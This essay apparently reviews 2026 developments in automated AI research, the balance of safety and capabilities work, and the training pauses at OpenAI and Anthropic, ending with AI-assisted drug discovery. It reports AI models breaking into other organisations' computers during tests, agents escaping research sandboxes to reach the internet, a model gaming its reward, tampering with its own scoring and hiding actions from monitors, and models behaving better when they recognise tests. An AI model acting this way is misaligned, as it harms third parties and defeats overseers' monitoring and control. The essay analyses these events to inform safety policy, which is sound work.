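An agent working on a benchmark can see after every attempt whether it is getting closer, but many research questions have no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

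One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a subject close to alignment. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that make a model's predictions unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference referee would.

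Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments themselves. People intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

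Their judgement was much worse than their engineering. Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had tried first, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and found many of the faults that the human referees later raised. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

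In the second study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. The referee called this "a huge leap". A similar mistake in alignment research could be dangerous. For example, an agent might run six tests for deception, find nothing, and report that the model was honest.

Two papers are a small sample, and the referees knew they were grading AI-written work. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated the second study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same faults, though this agent used up its budget in just over two days. They plan more tests with newer models, which may do better.

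The same model did well in the first experiment and badly in the second, so the difference probably comes mostly from the task. The agents were good at searching for improvements when they had a reliable score, but without one they struggled to decide what would count as an answer. This supports the division of labour that Chen and colleagues suggest, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine the results.

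### How much AI research AI already does

Outsiders know little about how far the companies have automated their own research. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, objects that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The following figures are all self-reported.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives agents and does not mean that an agent can replace three researchers. An agent might spend a day on something a person would have finished in an hour or decided not to do. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month.

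On 6 September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest.

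Claude writes 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, but people have to review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck. Staff surveyed for a report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. In August, however, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both could be true, because a person who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments and other people.

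People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated.

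None of these figures separates safety from capabilities. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up safety or capabilities more. They propose measures that would track this, which would be more useful for judging a trade between safety and speed than another count of lines of code.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

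If better AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could help produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or compute. In their model, this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The first term is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources behind the research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, which means doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The middle term therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

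Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI made research four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If AI only doubled productivity, each point added about 4 percent. For each point to add 15 percent, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive.

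So the loop does not seem to sustain itself yet, but this estimate is rough. The 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming much more useful, and the latest points may have added more than the first. The first term relies on data from 2024, and the middle term has almost no direct evidence behind it. A shortage of compute for experiments could also weaken the loop, however capable the AI researchers become.

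The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at making algorithms efficient, because a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement, which includes much of alignment research. A single large speed-up in capabilities research could therefore leave alignment research behind, even if the loop never became self-sustaining.

### When capabilities speed up more than safety

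Suppose each new generation of models needs 100 units of safety work before it is safe to use. Researchers do 10 units a month and a generation takes 12 months to develop, so they have time for 120 units, 20 more than they need. AI then makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The next generation is ready in three months, when researchers have done only 60 of the 100 units. The table compares ways to close this 40-unit gap. All the numbers in this example are invented.

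| Situation | Months per generation | Safety work a month | Total safety work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People only | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Capabilities 4 times as fast, safety twice as fast | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| The same, with a two-month delay | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Capabilities 4 times as fast, safety 3.3 times | 3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Capabilities 3 times as fast, safety 2.5 times | 4 | 25 | 100 |

In this example, safety research originally had enough time, but even at double the speed it now leaves nearly half the work undone. To finish in time, it needs at least five-sixths of the speed-up that capabilities research gets.

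At 20 units a month, the safety work for each generation takes five months, so a two-month delay solves the problem. A new generation still arrives every five months instead of every twelve, so the developers give up only part of the speed they gained from AI. But they have to accept the delay with every generation, and either their rivals have to accept it too or the developers need a large enough lead. Making capabilities research any faster would only lengthen the delay. At eight times its original speed, a generation would take six weeks and the necessary delay would grow to three and a half months.

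In the last row, a company moves compute from AI capabilities researchers to AI safety researchers, which might let it complete a generation in four months. This is better than the five months with a delay, but it works only if extra compute produces extra safety. The example also treats all safety work as interchangeable, although some steps may have to be done in sequence and AI may be unable to do some of them reliably.

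### Can people trust the results?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is one of the main supporters of automating alignment research. In *AI for AI safety*, he calls it the most important application of AI to safety. In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he proposes starting with research that experiments can check. AI systems would do a huge amount of this work, including research on how to evaluate other AI systems. For example, they could study how training in one situation affects behaviour in another, make models' internal workings easier to see, and look for signs of scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals.

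Better evaluation would then let people trust AI with research that is harder to check. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, though it could fail in many ways. The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports his first step by showing that agents can already improve models against tests that people provide. The rejected NeurIPS papers suggest the later steps will be much harder.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe three ways the plan could fail. The AI systems might sabotage the research, or they might find no solution and everyone would know it. The paper concentrates on the third, in which the AI systems are not scheming but produce a convincing safety case that contains a serious mistake. People then deploy a dangerous system because they wrongly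 believe it is aligned.

Such mistakes are likely, they argue, because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks with no clear test of success, such as deciding whether a set of experiments justifies trusting a model. Using more AI reviewers might not help. If three independent reviewers each miss one flaw in five, all three will miss fewer than one in a hundred, but three copies of one model with the same blind spots may all miss the same one in five. Extra compute would then produce more research, and more confidence in it, without making the research more reliable.

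A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. In the commenter's view, companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by how much money their AI earns, but people have only their own fallible judgement to tell whether a system is aligned. Companies can also recover from a failed capabilities project and try again.

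This is a plausible worry, but capabilities research has fuzzy tasks too. For example, the agent that failed to detect changes in tabular data was not working on alignment. If progress in capabilities also depends on judgement that AI lacks, AI might speed up the two fields by similar amounts. But a poor judgement about a superintelligence's goals might leave nobody to correct it, whereas one about capabilities usually wastes a company's money and time.

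Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because some alignment experiments may take longer. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes of training. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see it reliably.

People could do the fuzzy tasks themselves and leave the rest to AI. In the example, they can do 10 units a month, so they can finish at most 30 units of fuzzy work in a three-month generation. If the generation needs 40, that work will take four months, even if AI does the other 60 units instantly. Compute can replace alignment researchers where the tests are good, but the remaining work still takes human time, and the developers have to wait for it or go ahead without it.

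## What the pauses of 2026 cost and what they bought

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back parts of their AI development in 2026 so that safety work could catch up. Several of these pauses followed the discovery in July that both companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations that Anthropic declined to name. The pauses are the best evidence so far of what companies do when they give up speed for safety, but the pauses were short, and none of the models was superintelligent.

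Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The tasks and the software that scores the attempts make up a training environment. Pretraining, an earlier stage and the most expensive one, gives a model its basic abilities by having it learn from an enormous collection of data.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | For how long | Reason |
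|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to training environments | About a month | Staff could not check new environments fast enough |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until each team met its goals | Exposure to attack was growing faster than defences |
| Before 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
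| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not given | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments | Up to several weeks | Its own models' break-ins |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A model had gained limited access to the internet |
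| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it |

### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow the release of its Astra model because early tests suggested that it might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had slowed one of its own models for this reason before, and quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

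OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did with the time. Engineers isolated research systems from the internet and from one another. They also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which the company's more capable models used tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. Many research projects had to wait until engineers could move them to the new systems. Safety and alignment projects went first, so capabilities research was further back in the queue for a few weeks.

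OpenAI says these changes came at "great cost" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company that trains models on more than 100,000 chips.

If OpenAI monitored most of its research, the monitoring would take much more from that research each year than the August pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it watches, so a fixed compute budget would cover a sixth less monitored work. The pause lasted two weeks, or about 4 percent of a year.

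OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models given very hard tasks had the opportunity to attack nearby systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. Astra's system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model, adds that monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

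These improvements are large, but we can't tell how much the pause contributed. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, including changes to pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning. The tests compare two different models instead of one model before and after the pause. The system card also acknowledges that Astra's ability to recognise tests limits what we can conclude from the results, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested.

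OpenAI also tested the safeguards on its released products afterwards and found that they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. So part of the work in August was giving research models protection that customers' models already had. OpenAI might have been able to do this earlier without a pause.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Astra came from the largest training run the company had ever completed, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So the slowdown delayed OpenAI by weeks, and the company still had a more powerful product by early autumn.

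Seventeen days after that release, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work again. This pause was shorter than the one in August but wider, because it also covered the use of frontier models inside the company. OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems, and some of them reached the internet. The company reported this result itself in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Engineers fixed the weaknesses before training resumed on 1 October.

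One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so finding it helped other organisations too. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither news report gives a figure for how often agents escaped before and after the repairs, so the safety gain from this pause is unknown.

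METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products. The two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

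OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This was a bigger commercial sacrifice than a short break in training, since the model was nearly ready to sell. The halt also suggests that Astra's good results in August did not carry over reliably to the next version. OpenAI has not published any measurement of how much the halt improved the model's safety.

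### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had begun to trade some speed for safety before the July discoveries. In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning because a model had started cheating to get high scores, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, while engineers rebuilt the checking system and the environments' owners looked for faults.

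During that month, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using. Some contained tasks that no model could complete, and others rewarded cheating. An environment could return to training only after its owners fixed it and it passed a new review.

Anthropic later tested the effects of such faults by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. No other Anthropic model in the comparison behaved as badly, including the same model before this training.

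This is the best published evidence that one of the year's pauses made models safer, because it connects the work to a change in behaviour. But it probably overstates the effect of the April freeze, because the experimental model trained only on faulty environments, which made up roughly a tenth of the normal mix. Anthropic also thinks faults it missed may have contributed to the break-ins.

Also in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly 3 percent of the 5,567 Anthropic employees counted on LinkedIn in July. Their move mainly meant fewer new features for customers, and in Gan's terms it may not have slowed the frontier at all. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, which would have slowed capabilities research, but Anthropic does not say how many.

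The work made the company's systems harder to break into and unexpected behaviour easier to notice. Each team had to meet goals set by the company before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. However, protecting a model from thieves is not alignment research and would not correct a model that had learned to cheat.

After the July discoveries, Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly stopped its own. It also shut down riskier training environments for several weeks. New software now blocks attempts to escape from a test before they take effect. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, as had both the outside and internal tests. Anthropic published no measurement of how much this pause improved safety.

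Anthropic's longest delay began in November. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. He wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* by StanislavKrym (2026).

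Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. That number is evidence of work done, but we can't estimate how much the fixes reduced risk without knowing how serious the weaknesses were.

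### The letter and the two essays

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for much less than what Anthropic later did on its own. It called for tools to slow automated AI research and took no position on when to use them. thezvi thinks this wording helped it attract so many signatures, because people who opposed an immediate slowdown could still sign. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

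An early count of the letter's signatures found 546 from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). With shares this small, the letter is weak evidence about what the average employee thinks. But its supporters included people with power over the pace of research, such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

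By September, Amodei wanted to slow down immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he feels the harm of delay personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he had come to believe that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. The Hugging Face break-in also persuaded him that large groups of more capable agents could do serious harm.

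NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the three steps he proposed. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have and let them publish their findings. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on capability growth, with governments relaxing competition law where necessary. Finally, governments would seek agreements with other countries, especially China, that accounted for the risk of secret cheating.

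In his second essay, published in November, Amodei asked Congress to make such measures compulsory. One of his proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

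The length of the wait matters. In the earlier example, AI let a company build a new generation in three months, but the safety work for it took five. A 60-day wait would close that gap, and a 14-day wait would close less than a quarter of it. Both estimates assume that the wait delays the next generation by its full length, but the delay may be shorter because people and older models can continue the research.

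Anthropic's rule makes a useful exception for safety research, which a new model may do during the two-week wait. The best model available for research is then used only for safety, which is a very direct form of differential technological development. The advantage could be considerable if AI help matters as much as METR found in November. According to UNN, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI help.

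Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the plan, reports the objections of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He objected that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules for the largest developers to protect them from competition, since they can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. These are reasonable worries about how a law might work, but they don't show that voluntary restraint would be enough.

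Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asks for too little. Amodei defends Anthropic's place at the frontier as part of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices because job candidates ask for them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate, that a company could set an example from second place, and that racing for the lead encourages others to race.

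Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose its benefits. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, answered his second essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Those limits would restrict how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it develops, and someone would have to find a way to measure the gap between AI and human intelligence.

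### Whether the delays came at a useful time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that developers should be able to slow down because making the next generation of AI safe could take longer than building it. They would then have to wait or risk destroying humanity. He accuses people who accept that this could happen but oppose any slowdown of planning to die if it does. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is speaking for himself.

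His argument holds even if AI does all the alignment research, because the AI would still need time. It doesn't show when to stop, and he mostly emphasizes "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. The employees request the same thing in their letter.

Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest once researchers have the real system. If he is right, a pause after that point reduces risk more than an earlier one. At the rates in his examples, a six-week pause would cut a 20 percent launch risk by about 2.6 percentage points if it came just after the system was built, but by only 0.1 points if it came before.

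By this standard, OpenAI's August pause was well timed for making Astra safer, because the model already existed and researchers could test it. Anthropic's November delay came before its next model existed, but much of the work was protection against theft, which has to be ready before the model is. Paul Christiano's worry about stolen models is a good reason to do that work early, even if alignment research would benefit more from a later pause.

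We can't tell from any of this whether 2026 was late in the development of superintelligence. If superintelligence is ten years away, few of these repairs may still matter when it arrives, though the habit and experience of stopping might. If it is one year away, six weeks is more than a tenth of the remaining time.

Bostrom warns that a pause could come too early, achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again. That outcome seems less likely after these pauses than after one based only on theory. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped mostly because of faults they could show to employees and investors, and they found more when they looked.

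### Whether the time went to safety

During each pause, at least some staff did work that they would otherwise have done later or not at all, but most of it was security and monitoring. The main exceptions were Anthropic's removal of incentives to cheat during the April freeze and OpenAI's changes to how it rewards models.

The difference between better containment and better alignment matters in the long run. A secure test environment can stop today's agents from reaching the internet, but a superintelligence might find a way out that no human tester had thought of, and then people would depend on its being aligned. If Soares is right that some pieces of alignment work take one person 25 years, a two-week pause makes almost no difference to them.

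Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a set period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that nothing guarantees companies will take enough time. It also reports that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. A company may gain little from pausing training if it loses the people who know how to use the time.

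### Whether rivals caught up

Every pause of 2026 was a company's own decision rather than a government or international ban, so competition limited how long it could last. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because pausing alone might leave less careful developers in the lead.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one. Competition with China is therefore a much weaker reason to avoid a delay of this length than competition between American companies, although politicians mention China more often.

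Google did not wait, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It must have started developing them well before Anthropic's delay, so they don't show that the delay helped Google catch up. Any loss to Anthropic would appear later, when the model it was due to start training in November comes out late. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back training, though they had no agreement to do so, and neither gave the other a clear advantage.

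Even a secure lead may be shorter than the safety work requires. One critic of Amodei guessed that if Anthropic had a three-month lead and used it carefully, the risk of an AI takeover would still be around 20 percent, but thought that two or three years, used well, would reduce the risk substantially. No company's own lead in 2026 was long enough to provide that much time.

Government pauses could last longer, but Bostrom lists other ways they could fail. The work might move to less careful developers or into secret programmes. If the rules exempted national security, the military might take over the most advanced research, with less openness and more interest in weapons. Badly designed rules could also keep safety staff busy with paperwork without reducing the danger.

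Carlsmith adds that algorithms are harder to control than chips, because a few people can improve them without a visible data centre. Better algorithms also make any chips that escape the rules more dangerous. Anthropic's delay has a mild version of this problem, because smaller experiments continue and could produce an overhang. Carlsmith also worries that enforcing an international agreement would concentrate power, or that democracies would restrain themselves while authoritarian governments caught up.

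### Whether work could resume on evidence

Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest rule for restarting. Each environment had to pass a new review, and each team that had moved to security had goals to meet. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August after putting new requirements in place, and resumed training in October after testing and repairing its systems. In both cases, the company that wanted to resume also decided whether it had done enough.

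The same is true of Anthropic's current delay. Amodei says he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, but outsiders couldn't tell whether he had a good reason to extend or end it. METR's access to the company should help, because it lets an outside group examine the evidence, though METR can't force Anthropic to wait.

In his September essay, Amodei preferred checkpoints to a pause without an end date. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developers would need evidence that it had particular safety properties before they could go further or release it. Checkpoints have an advantage over a fixed delay because developers who solve the problem early lose little time, while the others have to keep working. But checkpoints depend entirely on the tests, so Haggstrom's worry about systems that hide their misalignment applies here too.

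Carlsmith thinks that stopping everyone, which he calls "red-lighting", would be easier to organise internationally than deciding when to let them continue, or "green-lighting". Inspectors can check that large computers are idle without learning any company's secrets. To decide whether a new system is safe, they might have to learn how it works, and governments would be reluctant to share that with rivals. Even if a pause is easy to start, it may therefore be hard to establish that ending it is safe.

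Still, none of the year's pauses in training environments or reinforcement learning turned into a general halt, and most of the work resumed within weeks. Pauses this short can't show whether wolajacy is right to fear that investment would lose momentum, a much greater danger under a ten-year government ban.

### Should a company stop if its rivals won't?

OpenAI and Anthropic always intended to resume. Some campaigners want them to stop for good, whatever their rivals do, and want their employees to resign. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a global pause, one of several similar plans he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. He therefore wants to preserve Plan C, his name for trying to make AI safe while the race continues.

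Alexander expects a large share of good outcomes to come from Plan C. The plan works better if the leading companies employ many people who understand alignment and care about it. If those people resign, or the most careful company closes, the race continues with worse developers in the lead. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, but thinks a really good version of Plan C would succeed more than 90 percent of the time.

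Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world should prepare for both, though not necessarily that each person or group should. But he thinks it is seriously wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He thinks resignations draw attention to the danger and make a global pause more likely. He suspects that moderate use of this strategy would help even without a pause, though he is unsure. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, finds it wild to expect one company to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

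The dispute depends on how much a careful company would raise the chance of a global pause by stopping, and how much it would lower the chance of success without one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a global pause, and that success is 90 percent likely with one and 70 percent likely without. The overall chance of success is 72 percent. If the company stops, the chance of a global pause rises to 15 percent, but the chance of success without one falls to 68 percent because the remaining developers are worse. The overall chance falls slightly, to 71.3 percent.

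Now suppose that success without a pause is only 40 percent likely, and that stopping lowers this to 38 percent. The overall chance of success then rises from 45 to 45.8 percent. The company's decision has the same effects in both cases, but it helps only when continuing the race is very dangerous. Someone with Alexander's confidence in Plan C should want careful people to stay, while someone who shares Habryka's doubts has more reason to want them to leave. Mowshowitz's moral objection doesn't depend on this calculation, and a person who accepts it might resign even if doing so slightly lowered the overall chance of success.

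## Whether medicine and other routes can deliver the benefits without superintelligence

A company that stops developing AI gives up some chance of early cures, unless those cures can come from elsewhere. At least four other routes might provide some of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence. The dates in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | What it might deliver | When | Main limits |
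|---|---|---|---|
| Direct research on ageing | Later onset of many diseases at once | Ten to twenty years at the earliest | No proven treatment yet, and slow trials |
| Specialised AI for biology | Better drugs for particular diseases | From about 2027, a few at a time | Trials, factories and drugs that fail |
| Wider use of existing models | Earlier diagnosis and better use of known treatments | Now | Access to doctors, tests and medicines |
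| Human cognitive enhancement | Researchers better able to align a later superintelligence | 25 years or more | Children need time to grow up, and the law forbids much of it |

### Drugs that AI helped to find

The best clinical results so far come from zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. The Japanese drug company Takeda tested it in two trials with a combined 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. Patients took zasocitinib, an older drug called apremilast or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

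In two trials, 61 and 52 percent of patients taking zasocitinib had skin improvement of at least 90 percent after 16 weeks, compared with 17 and 16 percent of those taking apremilast and 5 and 4 percent of those taking a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Takeda has since applied for approval with data from nearly 3,000 patients, and American regulators aim to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

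These trials are good evidence that the drug works, but weaker evidence of what AI contributed. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI" without explaining how much of the design AI did. The protein it blocks, TYK2, was already a known drug target, so AI did not have to find it. Psoriasis also kills few people directly, so the main benefit of a better treatment is quality of life rather than longer life.

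AI apparently had a larger part in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a protein to block, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. About five million people have the disease, and they survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's trial.

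*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the drug in 71 adults in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* calls the drug safe and tolerable, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

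The doctors also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose, 60 milligrams, all at once, and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

Each group had only about 18 people, so chance could explain much of the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures puts the drug's advantage between slightly below zero and nearly 250 millilitres. The result justifies a larger trial, but it doesn't show that patients live longer.

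How much credit AI deserves for the discovery is also debatable. Zuojun Xu, who leads the next trial, says in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. He and the company both have an interest in that claim. The AI also depended on earlier human work, since it designed molecules to fit a part of the protein whose structure scientists had already worked out. It may have found a drug that people would have missed, or found it a few years before they would have, and we can't learn which from a trial in patients.

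### Why cures arrive more slowly than ideas

Most of the time AI saved on rentosertib was saved before any patient took the drug. It took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to having a candidate drug, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the company now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a candidate, while the industry takes two and a half to four years. If so, AI saves 17 to 35 months.

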